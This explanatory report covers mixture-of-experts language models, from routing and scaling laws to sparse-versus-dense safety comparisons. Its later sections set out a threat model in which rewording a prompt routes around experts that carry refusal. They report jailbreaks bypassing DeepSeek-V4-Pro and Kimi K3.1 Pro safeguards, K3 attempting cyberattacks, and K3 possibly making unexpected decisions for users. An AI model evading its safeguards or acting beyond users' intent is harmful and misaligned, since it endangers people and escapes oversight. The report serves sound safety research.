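# Can foundation models keep scaling through sparsity and stay aligned and trustworthy?

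## How a sparse model works and what the question asks

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The best known are language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A network stores what it learns in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and adding parameters has been one of the main ways to make models more capable. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so a model with ten times the parameters needs roughly ten times the arithmetic per token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can add parameters without a proportional increase in arithmetic, because it stores many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Most of the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now use this design.

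Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces the architecture to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues combined several expert networks with a gate that weighted them according to the input. Every expert ran on every input, so adding experts increased computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made a sparse version work at scale, using a gate that ran only a handful of experts out of as many as several thousand.

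Developers adopted sparsity because it lets them build capable models with less computation. They also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, avoid stating falsehoods and stay under human direction. The savings in computation have no bearing on whether that training holds up when most of a model's parameters are idle for any given input. Whether models can keep growing through sparsity and still behave well depends a good deal on how sparse models work.

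### From one feed-forward network to many

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token passes through the stack as a vector, a list of numbers (7,168 of them in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two models described below). Every layer changes the vector in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other tokens in the text. The feed-forward step then works on each token's vector separately. In the formulation given in *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), each step adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what earlier layers put there.

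The feed-forward network itself is simple. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual form, which has three matrices of parameters:

FFN(x) = W_down ( W_up x ⊙ Act(W_gate x) )

Two of the matrices each turn the token's vector x into a list of intermediate numbers. The network applies a fixed nonlinear function (Act) to one list, multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙), and uses the third matrix to bring the product back to the length of x. Each position in the intermediate lists is a neuron.

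An MoE layer replaces this one network with E networks of the same form, each with its own parameters, and adds a router. The router is a single small matrix, W_r. It multiplies the token's vector to produce one score per expert, z = W_r x. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities, rescales those k probabilities so that they again add up to one, and discards the rest. With qᵢ for the rescaled weights, the layer's output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts, in the formulation that Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, use:

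y = Σ qᵢ · FFNᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts only

In a toy example with four experts and k = 2, the token's vector is x = (1, 2) and the router's four rows are (1, 0), (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). Taking the dot product of each row with x gives the scores in the table.

| Expert | Router score | Probability after softmax | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.224 | 0.269 |
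| 2 | −1.0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.609 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.136 | 0 |

The layer selects experts 3 and 1, whose probabilities sum to 0.834. Dividing each probability by 0.834 gives the weights 0.731 and 0.269. Suppose expert 3 turns x into (1, −2) and expert 1 turns it into (3, 2). The layer's output is then 0.731 × (1, −2) + 0.269 × (3, 2), or about (1.54, −0.92), which the layer adds to x. The saving comes entirely from not running experts 2 and 4.

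Real routers often concentrate their probability much less than this one does. Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro trained a model of about a billion parameters with 27 experts in each MoE layer and k = 2. They found that the two chosen experts held on average only about a third of the softmax probability, which means many tokens had several plausible experts. The layer discarded the other two thirds.

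Some designs leave out the rescaling, and some replace softmax with a function that applies to each expert's score separately. All of them make a hard cut after the top k experts, which is the step that matters for what follows.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router in each layer chooses experts separately for each token, so no single expert handles the whole question. One sentence passes through hundreds or thousands of expert networks, and neighbouring words may take quite different paths.

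### Load balancing and shared experts

Without correction, a router tends to keep sending tokens to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues explained that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the experts chosen more often receive more training, become more useful, and are then chosen even more. Li points out that an expert learns nothing from a token it did not process, because training on that token adjusts only the experts that ran. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, add that imbalance also slows computation, because developers spread the experts of a large model over many chips and one overloaded chip holds up all the others.

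Load balancing is the remedy. The older method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = E · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of all assignments that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gave it. With four experts used equally, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If every token goes to the same two experts, with half the probability on each, the penalty doubles to 2. But the penalty competes with the model's real task. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a strong penalty can hurt performance when using experts evenly conflicts with specialisation.

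Wang, Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and gave each expert a bias, a number that the system adds to the expert's score when choosing the top k. After each batch of training text, the system slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the weights in the output still come from the original scores. If applied to the raw scores in the toy case, a bias of 0.6 would lift expert 4 from 0.5 to 1.1, past expert 1, so expert 4 would run instead of expert 1. In the trial with a three-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert carried 4% more than its even share, compared with 52% more under the penalty method, and the model predicted text slightly better.

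Because the router is trained to balance load across experts, which expert handles a token depends partly on the token and partly on how busy the experts were during training. This complicates alignment because the router may not send all dangerous requests to the same experts.

Tokens that go to different experts often need the same basic knowledge, so several experts end up learning the same thing. To reduce this duplication, Dai and colleagues set aside one or more shared experts that run on every token whatever the router chooses, so no input can avoid them. The shared experts are meant to hold the common knowledge and leave the others free to specialise. They are optional, and the large Qwen3 model that Li describes has none.

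### Two ways to count sparsity

A sparse model has two sizes. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses on one token. Sparsity is the fraction left unused, commonly counted either by experts, as 1 − k/E, where the model uses k of its E experts on each token, or by parameters, as 1 − active/total. A third convention is a ratio. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives Kimi K3 a sparsity of 56, which is 896 divided by 16.

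Two open-weight models from 2026, both from Chinese companies, show the current state of the design. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4 in April, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the configuration of the larger version, V4-Pro. The abstract of the report *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the main figures for that model, and Kimi's model card gives the rest.

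| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 93 (1 of them dense) | 61 |
| Routed experts per MoE layer | 896 | 384 |
| Routed experts chosen per token | 16 | 6 |
| Shared experts per MoE layer | 2 | 1 |
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 104 billion | 49 billion |
| Sparsity by routed experts | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Sparsity by parameters | 96.3% | 96.9% |

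Across all its layers, K3 runs 1,472 of its 82,432 routed experts on each token, and V4-Pro runs 366 of 23,424. Including the shared experts lowers the percentage of experts left unused only slightly, to 98.0% for K3 and 98.2% for V4-Pro.

The two measures differ slightly because attention, shared experts and some smaller parts run on every token. Li gives an approximate rule that active parameters equal everything that always runs plus the fraction k/E of the routed experts. For V4-Pro, that fraction is 1/64. Solving for the two unknowns gives about 24 billion parameters that always run and about 25 billion in the six experts chosen at each layer. The same calculation for K3 gives about 55 billion and 49 billion. These are estimates because both companies round their totals, but both indicate that about half of the parameters used for any token are the same for every token, which a figure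 like 98% doesn't show.

The two companies also route differently. DeepSeek-V4 uses the bias method of Wang and colleagues and adds a very light penalty. In its first three layers, a fixed rule replaces the learned router and assigns experts by token, so the word "poison" gets the same experts there in a detective novel as in a request for a recipe. K3 balances its experts using the distribution of router scores. Kimi (2026) introduced this method in the launch post and wrote that at this sparsity "routing and optimization become first-order challenges".

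### Alignment and trustworthiness as things to measure

Researchers disagree on what alignment means, as *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges. Broadly, an aligned system does what people want and should want it to do. Another survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), divides the goal into robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. These categories are sensible, but comparing sparse and dense models requires quantities that could differ between them.

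The most widely used measure is refusal of harmful requests. Testers give a model requests it ought to decline, such as one for instructions on making a weapon, and measure the share it answers. This share is called the attack success rate, and lower is better. Testers also need to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score but be useless.

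A model must also keep refusing harmful requests when tested with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals, and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Companies and hobbyists routinely fine-tune open-weight models. If a few hours of fine-tuning on harmless text makes a model unsafe, its safety was weak to begin with. Both tests measure the rise in the attack success rate.

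Alignment here means that a model refuses harmful requests and continues to refuse them. Trustworthiness is broader. It includes truthfulness, which testers measure as the share of questions a model answers without asserting something false. Researchers can also find out which parts of a trustworthy model produced an answer, and can check that explanation by predicting what those parts will do on new text. Finally, people can control a trustworthy model. *AI Alignment* defines controllability as keeping a system's actions and decisions subject to human oversight and intervention. A practical test is whether developers can remove or withhold one ability without damaging the others. Control matters for K3, for example, because its developers warn that when a user's intent is unclear, the model "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". They attribute this to training on long, difficult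 tasks and do not cite sparsity as a cause.

K3 and a dense model from another company differ in their data, safety training and much else, so a gap between their refusal rates is weak evidence about the effects of sparsity. Li makes the same criticism of capability comparisons across papers. The most informative evidence comes from models that differ only in design, or from experiments that change the routing inside a single model.

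All of these measures describe how a model behaves on tests. A model with a low attack success rate could still behave badly in situations that no tester thought to try.

### The worry

The case for concern starts with the possibility that only some of the experts hold a model's good behaviour. Designers want experts to specialise, and Dai and colleagues describe the ideal as each expert acquiring "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". Safety training also reaches only the experts that the router picks for the safety examples. If those examples are similar, most of the training may go to the same experts.

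Second, the router may not select those experts for some inputs. Suppose expert 1 in the toy case carries the tendency to refuse. If rewording the input raises expert 4's score from 0.5 to 1.1 and changes no other score, expert 1 is dropped from the computation and its share of the output falls from 27% to zero. A dense network has no router to cause such jumps. Shazeer and colleagues noticed these jumps in 2017 and called them "theoretically scary", though they had not seen them cause trouble in practice. However, they were measuring how well the model predicted and translated text, which would not have revealed a failure to refuse.

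There are decent reasons to doubt each step. Refusal could depend on attention or the shared experts, which together make up the half of the active parameters that every token uses. It could also be duplicated across many routed experts. Dai and colleagues set out to remove such duplication, which is wasteful for storing facts but would make refusal harder to bypass. A prompt that avoids the relevant expert in one layer must still pass through dozens more layers, with a new choice of experts in nearly every one. It must also keep the experts needed to answer correctly, or the model will comply but produce nonsense.

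The two steps also differ in who could exploit the model. If only the first is true, the danger comes mainly from people who have the weights and can switch experts off or retrain them. For K3 and DeepSeek-V4, that means anyone with enough hardware. If the second is also true, an attacker may need only a well-chosen prompt.

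## What sparsity adds to capability and where the gain stops

Developers accept the added complexity of routers and load balancing because a sparse model learns more than a dense one from the same amount of computation. They usually judge this by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. The loss on each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one in four gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Average loss falls fairly smoothly as models and datasets grow. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to this trend, and developers use them to choose a design before paying for a large training run.

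### Why idle parameters lower the loss

A good estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

C = 6 · N_active · D

where N_active is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Total parameters do not appear, so extra experts cost only a few more router scores, and they give the model more room to store what it learns. They are idle only on a given token. Over a long text, a balanced router sends some tokens to every expert, so training adjusts nearly all the parameters even though each token passes through few of them.

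Sparsity can also let a developer train on more text, because a model with a smaller active part uses less compute per token. With 10²⁰ operations, a model with one billion active parameters can train on about 17 billion tokens, and a model with half a billion can train on about 33 billion. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) raised sparsity while holding training compute fixed. They found that the best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so they trained on more tokens, and their loss fell.

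*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark et al., 2022) found that sparse models generally beat dense ones, but by less as the underlying model grew, which suggested that sparsity would mainly help small models. According to Abnar and colleagues, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) attributed the shrinking advantage partly to the experiments, which had used the same number of training tokens for every model and experts of a constant size. With adjusted training lengths and smaller experts, they found that sparse models beat dense ones at any compute budget.

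The result changes if memory limits the total number of parameters, as it does when a model must fit on a particular machine. Raising sparsity then means using fewer of the same parameters on each token in exchange for training on more text. Abnar and colleagues found that loss then follows a U-shaped curve, with the lowest loss at an intermediate sparsity. A model that is small for its training budget gets worse if it is too sparse, while one that is large for its budget keeps improving as sparsity rises.

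### A scaling law with a sparsity term

The standard law for dense models has one term for size, one for data and a constant. Abnar and colleagues added two terms containing the sparsity S:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ · N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters, and researchers fit the other letters, except D and S, to the results of training runs. The first term is the loss due to limited capacity, which shrinks as the model grows. The second is the loss due to limited data. The third is a direct effect of sparsity that does not depend on the model's size, and the fourth lets the effect of sparsity vary with size. 1−S is roughly the active fraction of the model, so (1−S)·N is roughly the number of active parameters. When δ and γ are equal, the fourth term is a penalty for having few active parameters. In the dense law, the constant e is the loss that remains with unlimited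 parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha at Amazon ran the largest recent test of this formula in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026). They trained about 150 sparse models from scratch, with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. They measured sparsity by parameters, whereas Abnar and colleagues had measured it by experts. They also added G, the fineness of the experts, to the formula's fourth term. G is the width of an ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert, so at G = 4 each expert is a quarter as wide. Finer experts reduced the penalty for sparsity, but in the actual runs the benefit levelled off between G = 4 and G = 8.

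The table uses their published coefficients to show the effect of the terms. It takes a model with one billion active parameters and G = 4, trained on 50 billion tokens, and changes only the number of idle parameters, so the arithmetic per token is the same in every row.

| Sparsity by parameters | Total parameters | Capacity term | Both sparsity terms | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 billion | 0.897 | 0.207 | 1.955 |
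| 90% | 10 billion | 0.758 | 0.257 | 1.867 |
| 95% | 20 billion | 0.705 | 0.284 | 1.840 |
| 98% | 50 billion | 0.640 | 0.323 | 1.815 |

The data term and the constant add about 0.852 to each row. Going from 2 to 10 billion total parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.089, but the next fivefold increase lowers it by only 0.052. The capacity term keeps falling, but the sparsity terms offset a growing part of that gain. In this example the predicted loss starts to rise somewhere past 99% sparsity, but Sarkar and colleagues trained no models that sparse, so that turning point is a guess.

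Sarkar and colleagues warn that several combinations of coefficients fit their data about equally well, so the sum of the terms is more reliable than the individual terms. In their fit, λ is positive and the third term grows as a model gets sparser, whereas Abnar and colleagues found a negative λ, which makes the same term shrink. Both groups found that loss falls with sparsity over the range they tested, though they define sparsity differently. Because their fits disagree on the sign of λ, neither is a good guide to what happens as S approaches 1.

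### Where hardware stops the gain

If only the number of operations mattered, developers should apparently make models as sparse as they can. Sarkar and colleagues calculated the best design for five compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 6 × 10²⁰ operations. At every budget, the predicted loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the limit of their tested range at about 98%.

But developers pay for time on chips, and a sparse model uses chips less efficiently. Processors work fastest on large matrix multiplications, and adding experts breaks the work into smaller ones. If a layer chooses 2 of 32 experts for each of 8,192 tokens, each expert gets 512 tokens on average. With 96 experts, each gets about 171. The chips must also send each token to wherever its experts are stored and bring the results back, and the idle parameters take up memory. Li notes that once each expert receives too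 few tokens at a time, the theoretical savings in arithmetic no longer make training faster.

Sarkar and colleagues put these costs into a system called MOSAIC, which combines the scaling law with a model of how fast a given cluster can train a given design, based partly on measured speeds. On 512 chips, the sparsest design they considered took 1.70 times as long per useful operation as the densest. When the budget was a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of days, an intermediate sparsity was best. For 32 chips and five days, its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design. For 256 chips and 20 days, MOSAIC selected a model that uses 2 of 96 experts in each layer, with 14.5 billion active parameters and a sparsity of 95.6%. Across different cluster sizes and run lengths, the best sparsity stayed between about 92% and 96%, with no clear trend.

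This best sparsity is a prediction, with less evidence behind it than the 150 runs might suggest. The 256-chip design is about 150 times beyond the largest run used to fit the law. Sarkar and colleagues trained four larger models as a check, one with 250 billion parameters. The measured speeds matched the predicted order, and the ranking of the two leading models depended on whether they were compared by arithmetic or by chip time. However, the model that gained from counting chip time was slightly sparser than its rival, at 96.6% against 95.6%, and also had coarser experts and more active parameters. The check supports the argument that hardware should influence design, but it does not show loss getting worse as sparsity rises.

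Current practice is at least compatible with the prediction. By parameter count, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 96.9% sparse and Kimi K3 is 96.3% sparse. Li's figures for Kimi K2, Moonshot's previous generation, also give 96.9%, so K3 uses a slightly larger fraction of its parameters than K2 even though it uses a smaller fraction of its experts. These models lie at or just above the top of the range that MOSAIC favours. Because developers copy each other's designs, the similarity between their models is weak evidence that this level of sparsity is optimal.

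The limit can also move as training software improves. Sarkar and colleagues modelled fairly basic software, and they expect that better software could change which designs are best. DeepSeek wrote its own code to overlap the experts' computation with communication and memory access, which hides some of the delay that puts sparse models at a disadvantage.

The scaling laws also leave out training instability. The DeepSeek team reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that loss jumped suddenly during training, that the jumps were always linked to extreme values in the MoE layers, and that routing seemed to make them worse. One of their remedies was to choose experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This slowed training by about 20% while it was on, so they switched it on only after a jump. They say they do not fully understand why it works.

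Sparsity also affects how best to divide computation between experts and attention. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* that the best share for experts grows with the training budget, but more slowly in sparser models. They conclude that very sparse models should keep relatively more of their computation in attention. This slightly strengthens the case that refusal could depend on attention instead of a few routed experts.

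### Knowledge gains more than reasoning

Lower loss is valuable only if it brings abilities people want, and sparse and dense models with the same loss can have different abilities. Abnar and colleagues found that loss predicted scores on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge about equally well at every sparsity level. But on reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. They suspected that the sparser models did too little computation per token. Consistent with this, they found that prompting models to reason step by step, which makes them compute more before answering, helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters.

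Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) ran a more thorough test in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained a family of models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics, varying the width of the model, the number of experts per layer (from 8 to 256) and k (from 2 to 16). They then tested the models on recalling facts (TriviaQA), choosing the sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K and GSM-Plus).

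Adding experts consistently lowered the training loss, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose steadily as it fell. In mathematics, however, the loss on the correct answers first fell and then rose as the number of experts grew, even though the training loss was still improving. Greater sparsity helped with mathematics too among models with few active parameters, but among those with many, the denser models did better. Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern on two programming tests when they repeated the experiment with models trained mostly on Python code.

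They offer two explanations. The first is that reasoning seems to need more computation per token, which a larger k provides. At the same ratio of data to parameters, models with a larger k did better at mathematics. The second is that each expert gets less training when there are more of them. With 8 experts and k = 2, an expert sees a quarter of the tokens on average, or about 31 billion. With 256 experts, it sees about one billion. This may hurt reasoning more than recall, because learning a method for solving problems may take a lot of practice, while a fact may only need to be stored.

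Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, about the same ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found to be the best use of a training budget for dense models. The experiment doesn't establish this ratio as a general rule for sparse models, because every model in the main experiment was trained on the same 125 billion tokens. The peak at 20 tokens per parameter was therefore also a peak at about 6 billion parameters, and the results cannot show whether the ratio or the model size matters. Separating the two would require varying the amount of training text as well and checking whether the best size changes with it.

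Nakamura and colleagues also trained one design, with 16 experts and k = 2, on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion. Its TriviaQA accuracy rose from 28% to 54%, but its GSM8K accuracy rose only from 32% to 36%. They attribute the small gain in mathematics to a shortage of good mathematical text, which meant the longer run used mostly general web pages. This complicates their account, because the kind of data matters as well as the number of tokens. They acknowledge that with more data the best design could be sparser, even for reasoning.

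#### Further training and extra computation did not close the gap

Developers rarely use a model straight after this first stage of training, so Nakamura and colleagues tested two common ways to improve reasoning. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The other used extra computation when answering, by sampling 128 answers to each problem and choosing the most common one. Both raised scores for all the models, but those with too many experts still did worse at mathematics than those with fewer. Raising k only after training did not help either.

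The details leave some room for doubt. As the researchers sampled more answers, the decline gradually eased in models with k = 8 but worsened in those with k = 2. When they removed the training data most similar to GSM8K, the pattern remained but changed somewhat after reinforcement learning, which they left for future work to explain. Sparsity is also not the only possible cause of a gap between models with equal training loss, since they found that changing the learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the parameters) could produce a similar one.

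These results matter for alignment because they show how little a developer can infer from training loss. If two models can predict text equally well but differ at arithmetic, they could also differ in how reliably they refuse dangerous requests, which none of these scaling studies measured.

### What the largest sparse models show

The two DeepSeek-V4 models offer a partial check at a much larger scale. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, or 20.6 tokens per total parameter, almost exactly the peak that Nakamura and colleagues found. V4-Flash has far fewer parameters but trained on nearly as much text.

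| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Tokens per total parameter | 113 | 20.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts), base model | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts), base model | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), base model | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| MATH (competition problems), base model | 57.4 | 64.5 |
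| HMMT (competition problems), finished model answering directly | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| HMMT, finished model with maximum reasoning | 94.8 | 95.2 |

The base models are the versions before DeepSeek trained them to follow instructions and reason at length. With its extra parameters, V4-Pro's base model has far more factual knowledge than V4-Flash's but is only modestly better at mathematics, which fits the small-model results. V4-Pro also has nearly four times as many active parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of total parameters, and GSM8K scores above 90 leave little room for improvement in mathematics. Among the finished models, V4-Pro scores lower than V4-Flash on HMMT, a mathematics competition, when both answer without reasoning first, and they score almost the same with maximum reasoning.

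That last result differs from what Nakamura and colleagues found when they gave their models extra computation. But they sampled many separate answers of up to about a thousand tokens each, whereas the DeepSeek models learned to write very long chains of reasoning. A model that uses few parameters on each token can compensate by working through more tokens, but voting among short answers may not have the same effect.

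Large models can reason well even when they are very sparse. In the *DeepSeek-V4* report, V4-Pro, which uses about 2% of its experts at a time, scores 89.8% on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. As part of a more elaborate system, it also earned full marks on the 2025 Putnam mathematics competition, with computer-checked proofs. These scores do not show that V4-Pro's sparsity was the best choice for mathematics, because nobody has trained a denser model on the same data with the same budget.

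The small-model results may still apply when data is scarce. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model with 128 experts per layer and roughly 50 billion parameters in its experts, or about 2.5 training tokens per expert parameter. The largest open models have used far more tokens per parameter. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters, or about 15 per parameter. Training Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter would take 56 trillion tokens. If the supply of good text does not keep up with the number of experts, reasoning could stop improving before knowledge does, which would limit sparse models even on perfect hardware.

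### How they compare with closed models

DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. On IMOAnswerBench, it scored between Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (81.0%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (91.4%). On SimpleQA Verified, it scored 57.9%, above GPT-5.4 (45.3%) but well below Gemini (75.6%), so having a very large number of parameters did not guarantee the most knowledge.

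Kimi K3 came closer in July. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, and the next-best open model scored 51. K3 also came first among all models on a test of automating office software. Moonshot estimated that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. It credited greater sparsity, new forms of attention, new connections between layers, and better data and training methods, but didn't say how much each contributed.

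Closed developers mostly do not disclose how many parameters their models have or use per token, so such rankings do not clearly compare sparse designs with dense ones. Some of the closed models are sparse too. Nakamura and colleagues list Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the leading models that use a mixture of experts. As with refusal rates, K3's three-point deficit may have nothing to do with sparsity.

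## How sparse and dense models compare on safety and reliability tests

If sparsity weakens alignment, sparse models should do worse than comparable dense ones on the same tests. *MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an early systematic comparison of open sparse models with dense ones that have a similar number of active parameters. Later tests cover newer and larger models but have looser controls.

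### Small models matched by active parameters

Chen and colleagues compared sparse models from three families with dense partners. Switch-base and its partner, T5-base, were trained on the same data, and the MoLM models and their Pythia partners were trained on similar data. Developers made the LLaMA-MoE models by splitting Llama 2, a dense seven-billion-parameter model, into experts and training it further. The dense partner for these models, OpenLLaMA-3B, is separate from Llama 2.

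The researchers trained the MoLM and LLaMA-MoE models and their dense counterparts on about 50,000 ordinary instructions, with no safety-related examples. They then gave each model 412 harmful or controversial requests, including some for slander or hate speech, and scored the replies with three automatic judges. The sparse models did about as well as the dense ones, and their advantage was clearest in the smallest pair.

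This result is only mildly reassuring because these models had no refusal training that sparsity could weaken. In a more relevant follow-up, Chen and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into the training data, and harmfulness scores fell further for the sparse models than for the dense ones. Sparse models therefore seem to learn refusal from a few examples at least as easily as dense models do, though the experiment did not test whether that refusal withstands jailbreaks.

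The sparse models had a clearer lead in robustness, averaging 2.41 percentage points higher on adversarial inputs and 1.92 points higher on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. In the adversarial test, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another in examples that people had written to fool earlier models. In the out-of-distribution test, they judged whether sentences were positive or negative after the researchers had rewritten them in other styles, including those of Shakespeare and the Bible. Neither test involves persuading a model to do something it should refuse.

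The table gives the sparse model's score first, in percent. Higher is better in every column.

| Sparse and dense pair | Adversarial accuracy | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-base, T5-base | 50.4 / 48.3 | not tested | not tested |
| MoLM-350M, Pythia-410M | 48.1 / 45.5 | 3.7 / 1.8 | 37.1 / 38.9 |
| MoLM-700M (k = 4), Pythia-1.4B | 50.4 / 47.4 | 5.5 / 3.0 | 37.8 / 38.1 |
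| LLaMA-MoE-3B, OpenLLaMA-3B | 57.2 / 55.3 | 17.1 / 16.1 | 38.4 / 35.6 |

Natural Questions tests factual recall, and every sparse model beat its dense counterpart on it, which fits the finding that idle parameters mainly help with knowledge. Results were mixed on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, and they depended on details of the sparse design. A LLaMA-MoE model that chose 4 of 16 experts scored 37.4%, while one of the same active size that chose 2 of 8 scored 34.2%, and the dense model scored between them. When Chen and colleagues had the models select answers by contrasting the predictions of later and earlier layers, scores rose by roughly 20 points and five of the six sparse models beat their dense counterparts.

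In the same experiment, MoLM-350M routed restyled sentences noticeably differently from the originals, especially in the middle layers, but its accuracy held up better than that of its dense counterpart. This is some evidence that different routing is not harmful in itself, at least for judging the tone of a sentence.

### Newer models from the same family

Comparing two models from one developer removes some of the differences in data and training. *PsychoSafe* (2026) compares two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, a dense one with 27 billion parameters and a sparse one with 35 billion, of which about 3 billion are active. It tests them on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests that also come in reworded and encoded versions. Averaged over those versions, the sparse model complied with 26.9% of requests and the dense one with 25.4%. Under a different prompt, the dense model complied more often,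 with 19.0% of requests compared with 17.7% for the sparse one.

The gap was larger when the requests were disguised with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. The sparse model complied with 12.9% of these requests and the dense model with 4.7%. The sparse model's refusals could be weaker on unusual text, or it could be better at decoding the cipher, since a model cannot help with a request it cannot decode.

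*PsychoSafe* also describes fine-tuning both models to give better refusals. Afterwards, both almost never complied with the altered requests (25 times in 22,971 trials for the sparse model and 9 times for the dense one). But on XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that look harmful, the fine-tuned sparse model had the higher safety rate under one prompt, at 41.0% against 26.5%. So even for a single pair of models, which architecture looks safer depends on the test.

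A coarser comparison of Alibaba's previous generation of models also found no clear divide between sparse and dense. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), a study of refusals in cybersecurity, sorts models into three classes and puts the sparse Qwen3-30B and the dense Qwen3-32B in the same one. Four dense Qwen3 models of different sizes are spread across all three.

These comparisons measure refusal. They do not cover calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and provide little evidence about hallucination, the confident assertion of falsehoods. The evidence here on truthfulness still comes from the small models in *MoE-RBench*.

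### Tests of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 have no dense versions to compare them with, so tests of these finished products can't isolate the effect of sparsity. DeepSeek's model card for V4 (2026) contains no safety results. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that jailbreaks got past its safeguards in 98 to 100% of cases. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

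Kimi's newer model shows the same contrast. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the original K3 on cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network.

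These are serious weaknesses, but they don't show that sparsity is the cause. Comparing these models with closed American ones doesn't help much, because the American designs are mostly secret. The tests can also compare different kinds of product. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the safeguards of American models with their developers' system-level protections switched on, including separate classifiers where the developer had set them up. It tested DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added protections, as people would run them on their own machines. That is a sensible way to compare what users get, but part of any gap then comes from software outside the model.

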